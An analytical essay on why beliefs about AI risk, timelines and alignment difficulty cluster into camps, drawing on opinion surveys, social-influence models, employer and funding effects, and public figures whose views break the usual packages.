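Suppose two newcomers to the AI debate both give hard alignment a 50% chance, but one gives early AI a 90% chance and the other gives it 10%. A researcher who gives early AI 90% and hard alignment 80% reports an experiment suggesting that alignment is hard. Before the report, both newcomers thought this result was as likely as not. They would raise their estimate for hard alignment to 60% if they were sure the result was real, and lower it to 40% if they were sure it was not.

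With m = 2, the newcomer who shares the researcher's timeline is at a distance of 0.3 and is 70% confident in the result. Her new probability that alignment is hard is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54%. The other newcomer is at a distance of 0.85 and is only 15% confident in the result, so his probability falls to 43%. The two agreed about alignment before they heard the report, but are now 11 points apart because they disagree about timelines.

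The gap depends on how people treat sources they distrust. If the second newcomer ignored the report instead of taking it as evidence for the opposite, he would stay at 50% and the gap would be 4 points. With much weaker mistrust (m = 0.7), both would move in the same direction, to 58% and 54%. In the model, people with mistrust this weak always influence each other at least a little and eventually agree.

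Weatherall and O'Connor ran the simulation 1,024 times for each combination of settings. Beliefs on different questions always correlated more than they did when people judged trust separately for each question, though which beliefs ended up together was random. The correlation was usually strongest at intermediate levels of mistrust, because very strong mistrust split the group into four camps, one for each combination of beliefs. More mistrust also generally led to fewer true beliefs, because the people who were wrong ignored those with the most useful evidence.

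The model does not show that the camps in the AI debate formed this way. In reality, people also judge sources by their track record, and some sources are biased. The effect could even reverse if people trusted anyone who agreed with them on at least one question, because each new topic would give them another chance to find common ground. But the model still supports Dellsén's argument that people can produce excess correlation without reasoning badly.

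### Small links that grow

Communities can also strengthen links that start out weak. In *Why Do Liberals Drink Lattes?*, DellaPosta, Shi and Macy (2015) calculated 22,572 pairwise correlations between answers to a long-running American survey. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to read horoscopes and to like jazz, reggae and modern art. Differences in traits such as age, education and class left much of the connection between politics and lifestyle unexplained.

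DellaPosta and colleagues simulated people who interact mostly with others like themselves and adopt some of their opinions, and found that opinions with no natural connection became linked. When the researchers let people's backgrounds slightly influence their opinions, interaction made that influence much larger. Each shared opinion makes two people more likely to interact, which gives them more chances to influence each other.

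In the AI debate, the arguments give some support to linking early AI with a fast takeoff. If people who accept both beliefs spend most of their time together, those beliefs could become much more strongly correlated than the arguments justify. A correlation in the direction the arguments predict is therefore not necessarily warranted.

An odd combination may have an explanation other than social accident. *The Real Reason Liberals Drink Lattes* (Mutz and Rao, 2018) used a representative national survey to confirm that liberals drink more lattes, then tested three explanations. Researchers need to do the same for each pair of beliefs about AI, first checking that the two beliefs go together and then testing why.

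### Does knowing the literature change minds?

Field's survey can be used to examine the link between beliefs and vocabulary because Field asked respondents how well they knew several AI safety terms. These included "instrumental convergence", the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation, and "scalable oversight", methods for supervising AI systems more capable than humans. Only 21% knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, and 63% had at most heard of it.

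People more familiar with instrumental convergence were less likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23, 95% confidence interval about −0.40 to −0.05). Among those familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

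If so, learning about the research should make people more worried. Opinions hardly changed in Field's reading experiment, but it is a weak test because only 87 respondents continued past the reading, or about 22 for each of the four texts. The adversarial collaboration is a stronger test because its skeptics studied the case for AI risk at length, and they barely changed their estimates. However, the organizers had picked people who were already skeptical, and newcomers may be easier to persuade.

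Respondents could also accept the ideas without knowing the vocabulary. About half agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation, so at least one in seven respondents must have accepted this while knowing little or nothing about the term for it. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine-learning concepts. A critic could therefore argue that ignorance of machine learning explains concern, by the same reasoning that attributes skepticism to ignorance of safety research.

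Worried people may instead seek out the literature. This probably happens, but mild concern does not seem to be enough to prompt it. Although 77% of respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, at most about a quarter of them knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well.

People could also pick up both the beliefs and the vocabulary from their community. About 9% of respondents were AI safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship program in Cambridge. On average, they rated their agreement that people can always turn AIs off at 1.29 out of 5, compared with 2.93 among academics. This small group could account for much of the difference that Field found. The 23% of respondents who were familiar with scalable oversight amount to about 26 people, of whom about four thought people can always turn AIs off. If ten of the 26 were safety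 researchers and none of them agreed with the statement, then 25% of the other 16 would have agreed, compared with 41% of the respondents who did not know the term. With so few people, a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

So the community explanation fits at least part of the result, but a single survey can't show whether the fellowship changed people's minds or attracted people who already agreed. Surveying participants before and after the fellowship would help, though some might have changed their minds without it. A fellowship or reading group with more suitable applicants than places could find out by choosing among them by lottery. If those admitted became more worried than those turned away, and not just more familiar with the terms, the program would be the likely cause.

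### The dispute over the summit survey

One critic commenting on the survey of the February 2026 summit described an echo chamber in which organizers invite people partly because they agree with a set of ideas, give them memos by the group's most central people, poll them, and present the results as what "leaders and key thinkers" believe. His main example was the risk that people use AI to seize power. Several widely read memos had recommended giving this risk more attention, and 43 of the 59 guests then said it should get more or much more of the community's resources.

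The organizers acknowledged that they had selected the guests and that some had answered the survey after reading the memos. But they thought many guests had probably answered before reading much, although they did not have the full data. They had highlighted particular memos only at first, and soon ranked the memos by guests' votes. Some highlighted memos got fewer votes than others, while memos about the risks from AI that does what its developers intend did well. The organizers had started the survey partly because they already knew that people disagreed about priorities.

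The votes show that the organizers did not simply impose their own reading list. They don't rule out the complaint about invitations, because guests chosen for similar views would tend to vote for similar memos. The timing of the guests' answers would be better evidence. If guests who answered before the memos appeared were just as keen to put resources into this risk as those who answered later, the memos can't have produced the result, though the guest list still might have.

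The critic's echo-chamber argument is also weaker for views on P(doom) and on how well alignment was going, because the guests still disagreed widely about both. Priorities may be easier to influence, since a guest can accept a new argument that a problem is neglected without changing any forecast.

### Sorting among critics and skeptics

The AI safety community has attracted more study than its opponents, partly because so much of its discussion is public. Ahmed and colleagues examined its forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and concluded that several overlapping communities had merged into one with shared values and methods. They did not examine rival communities in any depth, so their work can't show that AI safety is unusual in this respect. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* makes the related criticism that researchers worried about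 existential risk escaped academia's drawbacks by building a separate intellectual world, but may have lost some of its strengths.

Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, compared AI safety with AI ethics, the field closest to critics who focus on AI's present harms. They used keywords to classify 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, along with the papers' authors, and then mapped who had written papers together. 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. The figure would be about 51% if researchers who worked only on safety or only on ethics had chosen co-authors from among themselves at random.

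AI safety and AI ethics researchers collaborated mostly within their own fields. Among collaborations involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with other safety specialists, and the figure for ethics was 68.2%. The connections between the fields depended on few people. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors from the network, the share of collaborations within one field rose to 90.7%.

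These figures describe research topics, and people who study the same topic have ordinary reasons to work together. Two safety researchers might disagree completely about P(doom). The separation was not total, since 51% of the authors with at least two papers had used keywords from both fields. But the study left out preprints and forum posts, where much safety research appears, so it may have missed the most isolated researchers.

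For skeptical machine-learning researchers, the evidence is indirect. In Field's survey, 70% of academics had at most heard of instrumental convergence. Many of them probably work among people who rarely discuss the case for AI risk, and a community can sustain its members' beliefs by never raising a subject as well as by arguing about it. Distrust may also carry over from one topic to another. One respondent complained that the extrapolations in a text about AI risk resembled those of the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose reasoning they already held in contempt. The respondent may have been comparing the two arguments fairly, or dismissing one writer because of the other.

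Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of accelerationists. Friendships, reading and deference could link their beliefs in the same way, and Weatherall and O'Connor's model would apply to them equally well. Without such a study, the fact that insularity is better documented in AI safety is no reason to think that accelerationists reached their views more independently.

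## Employer, discipline and funding

Besides colleagues, a job brings a salary, professional training and sometimes access to AI models that outsiders can't use. Any of these could affect what a person believes about AI risk. If they do, knowing where someone works should help predict their views.

### Occupation in Field's survey

Field compared safety researchers, academics and people in industry. The table gives each group's average rating of the nine statements, where 5 means strong agreement.

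| Statement (shortened) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
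| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Some AIs may be moral patients | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

Safety researchers differ from the other respondents on most of the statements. They are much less likely to think people exaggerate the risks, and they expect more from existing methods. Academics and people in industry give similar answers.

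The safety researchers' averages seem to come from only seven people. Every figure in that column is a whole number of sevenths (1.57 is 11/7 and 3.57 is 25/7), which would be unlikely with almost any other number of respondents. By the same reasoning, the other two columns fit 55 academics and 14 people in industry. Field's reported shares for each occupation also fit a total of 86 respondents rather than 111, perhaps because many people left the survey before reaching that question.

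Safety researchers and academics differ by 1.70 points on whether risks are overstated (95% confidence interval roughly 0.8 to 2.6), which is large enough to establish even with seven people. They differ by 1.17 points on whether existing methods can produce AGI, but the interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.1, and with nine statements to compare, one result like that could be due to chance. Academics and industry differ by 0.30 points on whether risks are overstated, which is well within what chance would produce.

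On a rough calculation from the published averages, occupation accounts for about a fifth of the variation in answers about whether risks are overstated. Without the seven safety researchers, it accounts for about 1%. So knowing that someone is a safety researcher helps predict their answer, but knowing whether a machine-learning expert works at a university or a company barely helps.

### Why LEAP found so little difference

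Murphy and colleagues compared the forecasts of LEAP's computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy experts. They tested each of the six pairs of groups on 68 forecasts, such as AI's future score on a mathematics benchmark. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 were statistically significant, and about 20 would be by chance if the professions had identical views. The excess is weak evidence that the professions differ, because many of the comparisons reuse the same people's answers to nearly the same question.

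Murphy and colleagues warn that tests comparing professions can miss real differences because each profession makes up only part of the panel. But if every pair of professions differed by a fifth of a standard deviation, groups of this size should have produced about 80 significant results. The typical difference is probably smaller. This counts against the common belief that economists expect slow progress and AI company staff expect fast progress.

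Field's survey and LEAP conflict less than they seem to, because academics and industry staff barely differed in Field's survey either. LEAP has no separate category for safety researchers and counts them among the computer scientists, industry staff or policy experts. LEAP's early questions were about how fast AI would improve and spread, while the largest gaps in Field's survey were on questions about danger and control. People who agree about how fast AI will improve can still disagree about whether anyone could switch it off.

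Safety researchers have also usually chosen their job because of what they believe about AI. Nurses and accountants probably have similar opinions about whaling, but anti-whaling campaigners will differ from both.

One check in LEAP comes close to testing this. People with ties to effective altruism, a label that LEAP also applied to anyone whose work focuses on AI safety, were 14% of those invited but 28% of those who responded. Weighting their answers down to 12% of the total did not noticeably change the panel's forecasts. But this check could easily miss a difference, because even if their forecasts were one standard deviation higher than everyone else's, the reweighting would lower the panel's average by only 0.16 standard deviations.

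LEAP is also a poor guide to opinion at the companies that build the most advanced AI. Only 20 of its 76 industry respondents worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia.

### Choosing a job that fits

One way beliefs can become linked to employers is that people choose employers who share their views. Suppose 20% of machine-learning graduates are very worried about AI, and these graduates are ten times as likely as the others to take a safety job. About 71% of new safety researchers will then be very worried, even though nobody has changed their mind.

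If employees share their employer's views on AI risk because people choose employers they agree with, recruits' views should already differ from those of other graduates when they start, and should change little afterwards. People who do change their minds should be more likely to leave. Yann LeCun's departure from Meta to work on world models fits this pattern, but it is only one case. An employer could test the explanation much better by surveying recruits before they start and again two years later.

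Self-selection also explains why views on AI differ so little between the broad professions in LEAP. Few people become economists because of what they think about AI, so economics departments are unlikely to attract optimists or pessimists in particular.

### Pay and prospects

Incentives could shape beliefs too. A person with shares in an AI company may find it uncomfortable to believe that its product could kill everyone. The same argument applies to safety researchers, whose grants and status depend on other people taking the danger seriously.

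If incentives shape beliefs about AI risk, a person's beliefs should shift after they gain or lose a stake. Employees who own shares should worry less than colleagues who do the same work but own none, and people may admit to more worry in anonymous surveys than in public.

Field's results offer little support for a simple version of this explanation. Industry respondents agreed least that safety work wastes time and were the most doubtful that existing methods can produce AGI, even though many of them presumably earn their living from those methods. Neither result is what self-interest would predict, but with only 14 people, neither is reliable.

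Company leaders may expect advanced AI sooner than other experts do. Murphy and colleagues report that the heads of leading AI companies predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its LEAP expert panel in April and May 2026. The median expert expected most of the panel to agree by 2050 that AGI exists, assuming they agree before 2100. Part of the gap may come from definitions, because the survey counted AI as AGI only if it outperformed top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

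Leaders of AI companies also have a financial reason to predict fast progress. A startup founder interviewed for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) said that the leading companies need to raise another $20 billion every year and have to manage investors' expectations. But leaders may know things that the panel doesn't, and people who expect fast progress are more likely to start an AI company. Comparing what leaders tell investors with what they forecast in confidence would help separate these explanations.

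### The calls for a slower pace in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,100 people who make their living from AI signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. That count is from July 28 (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), and it had passed 1,200 by the time The Decoder published *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. If the signatories' views simply followed their financial interests, we would expect them to oppose slowing AI down.

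The letter's signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. All three have a great deal to lose if AI development slows, so the letter is hard to reconcile with the simplest explanation, that people's beliefs about AI risk follow their financial interests. It doesn't show what most AI company staff think, though, because nobody knows why the others did not sign.

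The letter is also weak evidence about its signatories' P(doom). In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, thezvi explains that it asks for preparation rather than a slowdown now, so people could sign it without accepting any particular view of the risk. The signatories' comments vary widely. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". His colleague Joshua Achiam did not know what form the tools for pacing should take and hoped they would not become excessive, according to The Decoder. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis.

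Employees may just say what their employers want to hear. Signatures from Anthropic and OpenAI employees on the letter calling for a slowdown can't test this, because both companies welcomed the letter (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Meta is a better test because it declined to comment. Its chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed the letter and warned of "unprecedented social and safety risks". In September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace, and Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, disagreed. Zhao's public position was therefore closer to Amodei's than to Zuckerberg's.

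A more careful version of the story is that a slowdown suits companies that are ahead and hurts those trying to catch up. This could explain why Amodei and Zuckerberg disagreed. It fits the signatures less well, because staff at Meta and the smaller French company Mistral signed too, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI* reports. The story would be more convincing if leaders changed their positions whenever their companies moved up or down the rankings.

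Knowing what leaders stand to gain is also not enough to predict their policies, because two leaders with the same interests can disagree about how large the risk is. Suppose a company will be worth $100 billion if nobody slows down, $90 billion if every company does and $60 billion if it slows down alone, but a catastrophe would make it worthless and slowing down would halve the risk of one. A leader who puts that risk at 20% should expect the company to be worth $80 billion if nobody slows down and $81 billion if everyone does, so he should support a joint slowdown even if he cares only about money. A leader who puts the risk at 4% should oppose it, because he should expect $96 billion if nobody slows down and about $88 billion if everyone does. Neither should slow down alone, which is the problem the letter describes.

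### Training and inside knowledge

People also learn from their training what counts as good evidence. An economist may look for past cases of new technologies spreading, while an engineer may look at how quickly test scores are rising. If training explains these differences, economists who work for AI companies should think more like other economists than like the engineers at the same company. Differences between disciplines should also be largest on questions where their methods give different answers.

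The study by Karger and colleagues fits this second prediction. The economists and a combined group of AI industry and policy staff both gave a median forecast of 2.5% annual GDP growth up to 2030. When the researchers asked them to assume rapid AI progress and forecast growth in the late 2040s, the economists said 3.5% and the AI group said 5.3%. The groups agreed when they could rely on recent growth rates, but not when they had to work out how unfamiliar technology would affect an economy. However, the AI group may have imagined more capable AI, or AI work may have attracted people who already expected the technology to have large effects. Opinions also varied much more within the groups than between them.

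Koçak and colleagues found that, within a given topic, optimistic and pessimistic podcast guests used a similar mix of facts, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. If the two sides had learned to trust different kinds of evidence, their premises should have differed more. But these categories may be too broad to show such a difference, because an argument from the history of electricity and one from a thought experiment could both rest mainly on causal claims.

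When people with similar training disagree, their discipline is less likely to be the reason. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, mostly from universities and leading AI companies. The academics were more skeptical than the company researchers that self-improving AI would lead to explosive growth. Most people in both groups do machine learning research, so the difference probably reflects their employers more than their discipline. The sample is small, and the interviewers found ten of the participants through professional connections and recommendations.

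Company researchers may also know more because they can use unreleased models, which would justify part of the correlation between employer and belief. This knowledge gap could widen if companies or governments increasingly reserve their most capable coding and research systems for internal use, as 17 of the 25 researchers expected.

Former employees could help separate the effects of information from those of incentives. They keep what they learned but may no longer have a financial stake. If incentives were the main cause of their views, those views should drift towards those of academics soon after they leave. If information matters more, their views should change mainly as that information becomes outdated. Field, Douglas and Krueger spoke to four former company researchers, too few to test this.

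### Who pays for the research

Funders can produce a link between beliefs and institutions without changing anyone's mind. If a foundation gives grants mainly to people who think alignment is hard, more of them can afford to stay in the field. One would then expect its grantees to agree with each other more than its applicants do, and the balance of opinion in the field to shift when the foundation changes its priorities.

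Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a major funder of AI safety research and also paid for much of the evidence about what experts believe. It funded the adversarial collaboration and the study by Karger and colleagues, and it co-funded LEAP with Craig Falls. The ERA Fellowship in Cambridge funded Field's 2025 survey and also supplied most of the safety researchers who answered it.

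If Open Philanthropy had pushed the results towards alarm, respondents in the surveys it funded should be more worried than similar people asked the same questions in other surveys. Nobody seems to have made that comparison, but the published results don't look especially alarming. LEAP's experts expect slower progress than company leaders do, and the economists forecast growth close to recent rates. Arvind Narayanan, who argues that AI is a normal technology, co-wrote the LEAP report.

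A funder may have more influence over who takes part. Occupation closely predicts P(doom) in the adversarial collaboration, but only because Rosenberg and colleagues recruited the concerned participants through Open Philanthropy's staff and the wider effective altruism community, and most of the skeptics from among superforecasters.

The referrals matter less for finding out why people disagree, but concerned people in the same circles may share arguments that other concerned people would reject. Repeating the exercise with concerned academics who have no connection to the foundation would show whether they name the same cruxes.

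People who run surveys with other funders also have to decide who counts as an expert. Almost all of the 272 participants in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* had worked on AI risk for at least two years. A researcher who looked into the subject and decided it wasn't worth a career would usually not qualify. Only nine participants said they worked for a leading AI company, compared with 102 at universities.

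Researchers have paid less attention to AI companies' funding of academics. The LEAP team checked whether experts or their employers had financial ties to effective altruism, but its list of characteristics does not include grants from AI companies. Field asked people what they were working on, so a professor whose laboratory depends on a company's money would count as an academic.

If company grants make academics less worried, professors who receive them should answer more like industry staff than other professors do. On Field's questions, any such difference would be small because academics and industry staff gave similar answers. Company money might influence which problems academics study more than what they believe. The best test would be to follow academics who narrowly won a company grant and those who narrowly missed one. The two groups should hold similar views beforehand, so if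 the winners became less worried or moved away from safety research, the money would be the likely reason.

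## Positions that break the usual packages

Several public figures hold unusual combinations of beliefs about AI risk and can explain how those beliefs fit together, although some of the views people attribute to them are hard to confirm. This suggests that logic doesn't require the usual packages. An employer or a funder can make a combination of beliefs common even when the beliefs don't depend on each other.

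### Low risk at any date

A person could expect AGI soon and not fear it. Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, who launched a website called AI Optimists, are good examples of people who think the risk is low, but not clearly of people who expect AGI soon. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) reports in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* that they put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%. He gives no AGI date for either of them, and neither seems to have published a newer estimate.

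Expecting advanced AI soon is consistent with thinking the risk is low. Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI* describes an essay in which Pope criticizes the idea of a "sharp left turn", a sudden change in which AI becomes much more capable and departs from human values. (Open Philanthropy gave the essay a $50,000 first prize in 2023, so the foundation has also rewarded optimism.) Someone who doesn't expect a sharp left turn can expect today's methods of control to keep working as models improve. If they put the risk at 1%, it matters little to them when advanced AI arrives, because another decade of safety research could lower that risk by at most one percentage point.

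### Doubts about language models

Byrnes shares Yann LeCun's doubt that language models will lead to human-level AI but draws almost the opposite conclusion about the risk. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) calls a P(doom) of 50% or less bafflingly optimistic.

Byrnes argues that language models get most of their ability by imitating human text, which makes them useful quickly but limits how far they can go. People can start companies and invent sciences that nobody taught them, so he infers that the brain must use a more powerful way of learning, one simple enough for the human genome to encode. He guesses that once researchers find it, they could train a human-level system from scratch on something like one gaming graphics card. He also thinks that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence would take at most about 30 person-years of research, whereas *AI 2027* assumes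 millions.

If that is right, takeoff would last at most two years, and perhaps almost no time. Tens of thousands of groups could afford to build such a system, so monitoring large data centers would achieve little. Byrnes expects the new method in "probably 5 to 25 years". His doubt about language models is therefore a reason for him to expect a fast takeoff and weak institutions. He is close to MIRI on most questions, and departs from the usual packages only in that he doubts current methods without feeling safe.

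The claim that so little work separates the first impressive system from superintelligence is the weakest part of the argument. One commenter on the post replied that less efficient versions of the new method would come first, and that these would need far more computing power and could be combined with language models. AI also took years to pass through the human range in chess and Go. A slower takeoff would give governments more time, but it would not by itself justify LeCun's optimism.

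Doubt about language models is also a poor reason to expect AGI to be distant. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will last about as long again as it already has. If the last major advance came *a* years ago, one version of the rule gives the chance of waiting more than *t* years for another as

a / (a + t).

The transformer, the design behind language models, is nine years old, so the rule gives a 50% chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. This is a very rough guide to when AGI might arrive, because the next such advance may not be enough for AGI. A stall in language models would also remove the strongest evidence that AGI is close.

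Gary Marcus has the same doubt about language models and supports regulation. According to Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025), he thinks they will probably never deliver the revolution that developers promised and that nobody can really align them. Marcus's *Mayday the White House is attempting to circumvent Congress* (2025) calls a ban on state AI laws a terrible idea, especially while there is no coherent federal response. His objection to the ban doesn't show how strict he wants regulation to be. In May 2026 he co-wrote an article, listed in Fortune's *Gary Marcus*, complaining that the United States has 1,200 AI bills and no good test for any of them.

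Marcus's position is easy to explain, since a product can be unreliable enough to need rules without being on the way to superintelligence. LeCun, Byrnes and Marcus all doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence, but they disagree on nearly everything people usually infer from that.

### Powerful AI and ordinary growth

The economist Tyler Cowen goes further than most people with short timelines. He thinks AGI already exists by the original definition, according to TBPN's *Tyler Cowen* (2025). But in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), he expects AI to add only about half a percentage point a year to economic growth, a figure he calls very much a guess. He says his low estimate has nothing to do with pessimism about what AI models can do.

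(TBPN's summary of the 2025 interview says half a point per *quarter*, which conflicts with Cowen's own text. TBPN's *Tyler Cowen* (2026) has half a point a year, and in a talk that New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) describes, he expects growth to rise from about 2% to 2.5%.)

Cowen's main argument is about bottlenecks. Suppose a new drug takes two years to discover and eight years to test and approve. If AI makes discovery ten times faster, the total falls from 10 years to 8.2. Further improvements in AI could save at most another 0.2 years, so the remaining steps matter more as AI improves. Cowen also expects sectors that adopt AI slowly, such as government, universities and health care, to make up a growing share of the economy. Half a percentage point of extra annual growth still adds up, because after 30 years an economy growing at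 2.5% is about 16% larger than one growing at 2%.

An economist could consistently agree with Cowen that growth will be slow and still have a much higher P(doom) than most economists. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) accepts that weak links delay the economic gains from AI, but points out that they may make the dangers arrive sooner. AI has to automate nearly every step to speed up growth, but an attacker who uses it to hack a virology laboratory or the financial system needs to break only one.

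People in the more worried camps can also accept part of Cowen's view. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI smarter than the top human geniuses in most fields will arrive less than four years after AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He expects human-level AI to take longer than that to spread through the economy, so superhuman AI would probably arrive while companies were still adopting the earlier systems.

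Cowen adds that markets aren't pricing in a rapid transformation, and he has challenged people who worry about AI risk to make predictions that investors could use. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) replies that the investment advice he has received from them was mostly bullish, such as buying shares in Nvidia. This advice is consistent with their worry, because someone who expects AI to become extremely valuable before it becomes dangerous has a reason to own the companies that build it.

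### Accepting AI successors

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University like Cowen, differs from most people in this debate about what would count as a loss. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he argues that humanity must free its artificial descendants to choose what they become. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* (Overcoming Bias), he applies the word to people whose behavior we have shaped without passing on any DNA. AI trained on human culture could qualify on similar grounds.

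Hanson has kept this view as the debate has moved on. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) disputes Yudkowsky and Soares's argument that a mind's training reveals little about what it will want in new circumstances. As his title suggests, the same reasoning could make any change in our descendants' minds look like a disaster. He also worries that human culture is becoming less adaptable, according to The Trajectory's *Robin Hanson*. He has written on Overcoming Bias that human-level AI might help if it arrives before our civilization falls.

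This position shows how much P(doom) can depend on values. Suppose two people both see a 50% chance that AIs will peacefully replace humans as the main force shaping the future. If one counts that as permanent loss of control and the other as succession, they may report a P(doom) of 50% and 0% even though they predict the same events. Someone who accepts peaceful succession may still reject a violent takeover, so a survey would have to ask about each.

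### Obedient AI in the wrong hands

Some people worry less about AI escaping control than about AI that does exactly what a would-be dictator wants. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, has written a series of reports on AI-enabled coups. The summit guests who wanted more resources for this problem did not necessarily think it was more likely than loss of control, and one of them said their answers focused on which problems were most neglected. The skeptics in the adversarial collaboration provide clearer evidence, as they were far more worried about people misusing AI than about AI setting out to kill everyone.

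The usual link between hard alignment and high risk can reverse for the danger that people use AI to seize power. Suppose AI has a 30% chance of escaping control if alignment is hard and a 2% chance if it is easy, while people have a 5% chance of seizing power with AI if alignment is hard and a 20% chance if it is easy. Someone who thinks alignment is 80% likely to be hard should put the risk of escape at about 24% and the risk of a human takeover at 8%. If good news lowers that estimate to 20%, the risk of escape falls to about 8% and the risk of a human takeover rises to 17%. Human takeover is then the larger risk, and if the two outcomes can't both happen, the total falls only from 32% to 25%.

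### Are these combinations rare?

If a coherent combination of beliefs is rare, something other than logic may be keeping people from holding it. But rarity is hard to measure and depends on who is counted. Byrnes estimates that probably more than 95% of people working on AI safety think language models are on a continuous path to superintelligence. His evidence is informal, since he opened one forum and scrolled past 20 posts before finding one that neither assumed this nor dealt with today's models. Forum posts are better evidence of what people write about than of what they believe.

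A milder version of his combination is common among machine-learning researchers. Based on the totals in Field's survey, at least half of the respondents must have thought that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks but did not agree that existing methods could produce AGI.

Cowen's view is not unusual among economists either. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, describes a paper by two leading growth economists in which AI raises output by 4% by 2040 and a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. Cowen's growth forecast stands out among people who use AI every day and think AGI is here, but it may be part of the usual package for economists. Talk of AI successors may also be more common in some circles than it seems. Spinney (2026), in *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, describes a Silicon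 Valley dinner where the host told guests from the AI industry that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about biological reproduction. This is one secondhand anecdote, and the host was referring to uploaded human minds rather than AI successors.

A combination of views can also be rare because the views themselves are uncommon. If 5% of safety researchers doubt language models and 30% have a P(doom) above 50%, we would expect 1.5% to hold both views if the two were unrelated, or six people out of 400. The rarity would be a sign of social pressure only if far fewer people held both, such as one or none, and neither view gave them good reason to reject the other.

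### The joint statement

In November 2025, writers from two opposing camps published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025). The co-authors included Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen from the *AI 2027* side. Nicholas Carlini, a machine-learning researcher, brought the group together and wrote the first draft.

Five of the statement's eleven points of agreement are forecasts. One is that AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning systems that can do virtually everything top humans can, only faster and cheaper. Another is that strong AGI, if developed within the next decade, would not be a normal technology. The other three are that most existing benchmarks will soon saturate, that AI may nonetheless be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029, and that AI will matter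 at least as much as the internet.

The other six points are mostly about what to do. The authors agree that alignment is unsolved and that nobody should rely on it as the only defense. They want to keep AI from autonomously controlling critical systems, and they want more transparency and independent audits, and governments that understand the industry. They think it is generally good for AI to spread through the economy, and that rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous.

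Some of this agreement is weaker than it looks. The authors believe it is "possible" that AI will saturate the main benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but someone could say that whether they thought the probability was 20% or 90%. They all expect strong AGI no earlier than 2029, but the *AI 2027* authors agree "only barely". Kokotajlo's median was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. The policy points also leave out the most divisive proposals, such as a worldwide halt.

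The way the statement began is more persuasive, because people who set out to find disagreement are less likely to exaggerate how much they agree. At a two-day workshop in July 2025, Kapoor, Larsen and Carlini looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future and, to the surprise of everyone involved, found none.

These differences remain:

| Question | *AI 2027* authors | *AI as Normal Technology* authors |
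| --- | --- | --- |
| What happens when AI automates AI research? | Progress speeds up dramatically | Other bottlenecks, such as a lack of real-world data, limit it |
| What do high benchmark scores show? | Some are important evidence that automated AI research is close | Little about real jobs, many of which people will still do better for at least 50 years |
| When will AI stop failing at simple errands? | Probably within ten years | Probably much later |
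| Can other controls make up for unsolved alignment? | Only while AI is fairly weak | They will help to manage the effects of AI |

Most of these differences depend on whether AI can become vastly more capable without slow feedback from the real world. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that strong AGI within a decade would mean their view had failed, and the other side accepts that ordinary controls work for weaker systems. The two sides therefore agree on much of what would follow in either case but disagree about which case is coming. This suggests that a good part of each package is warranted.

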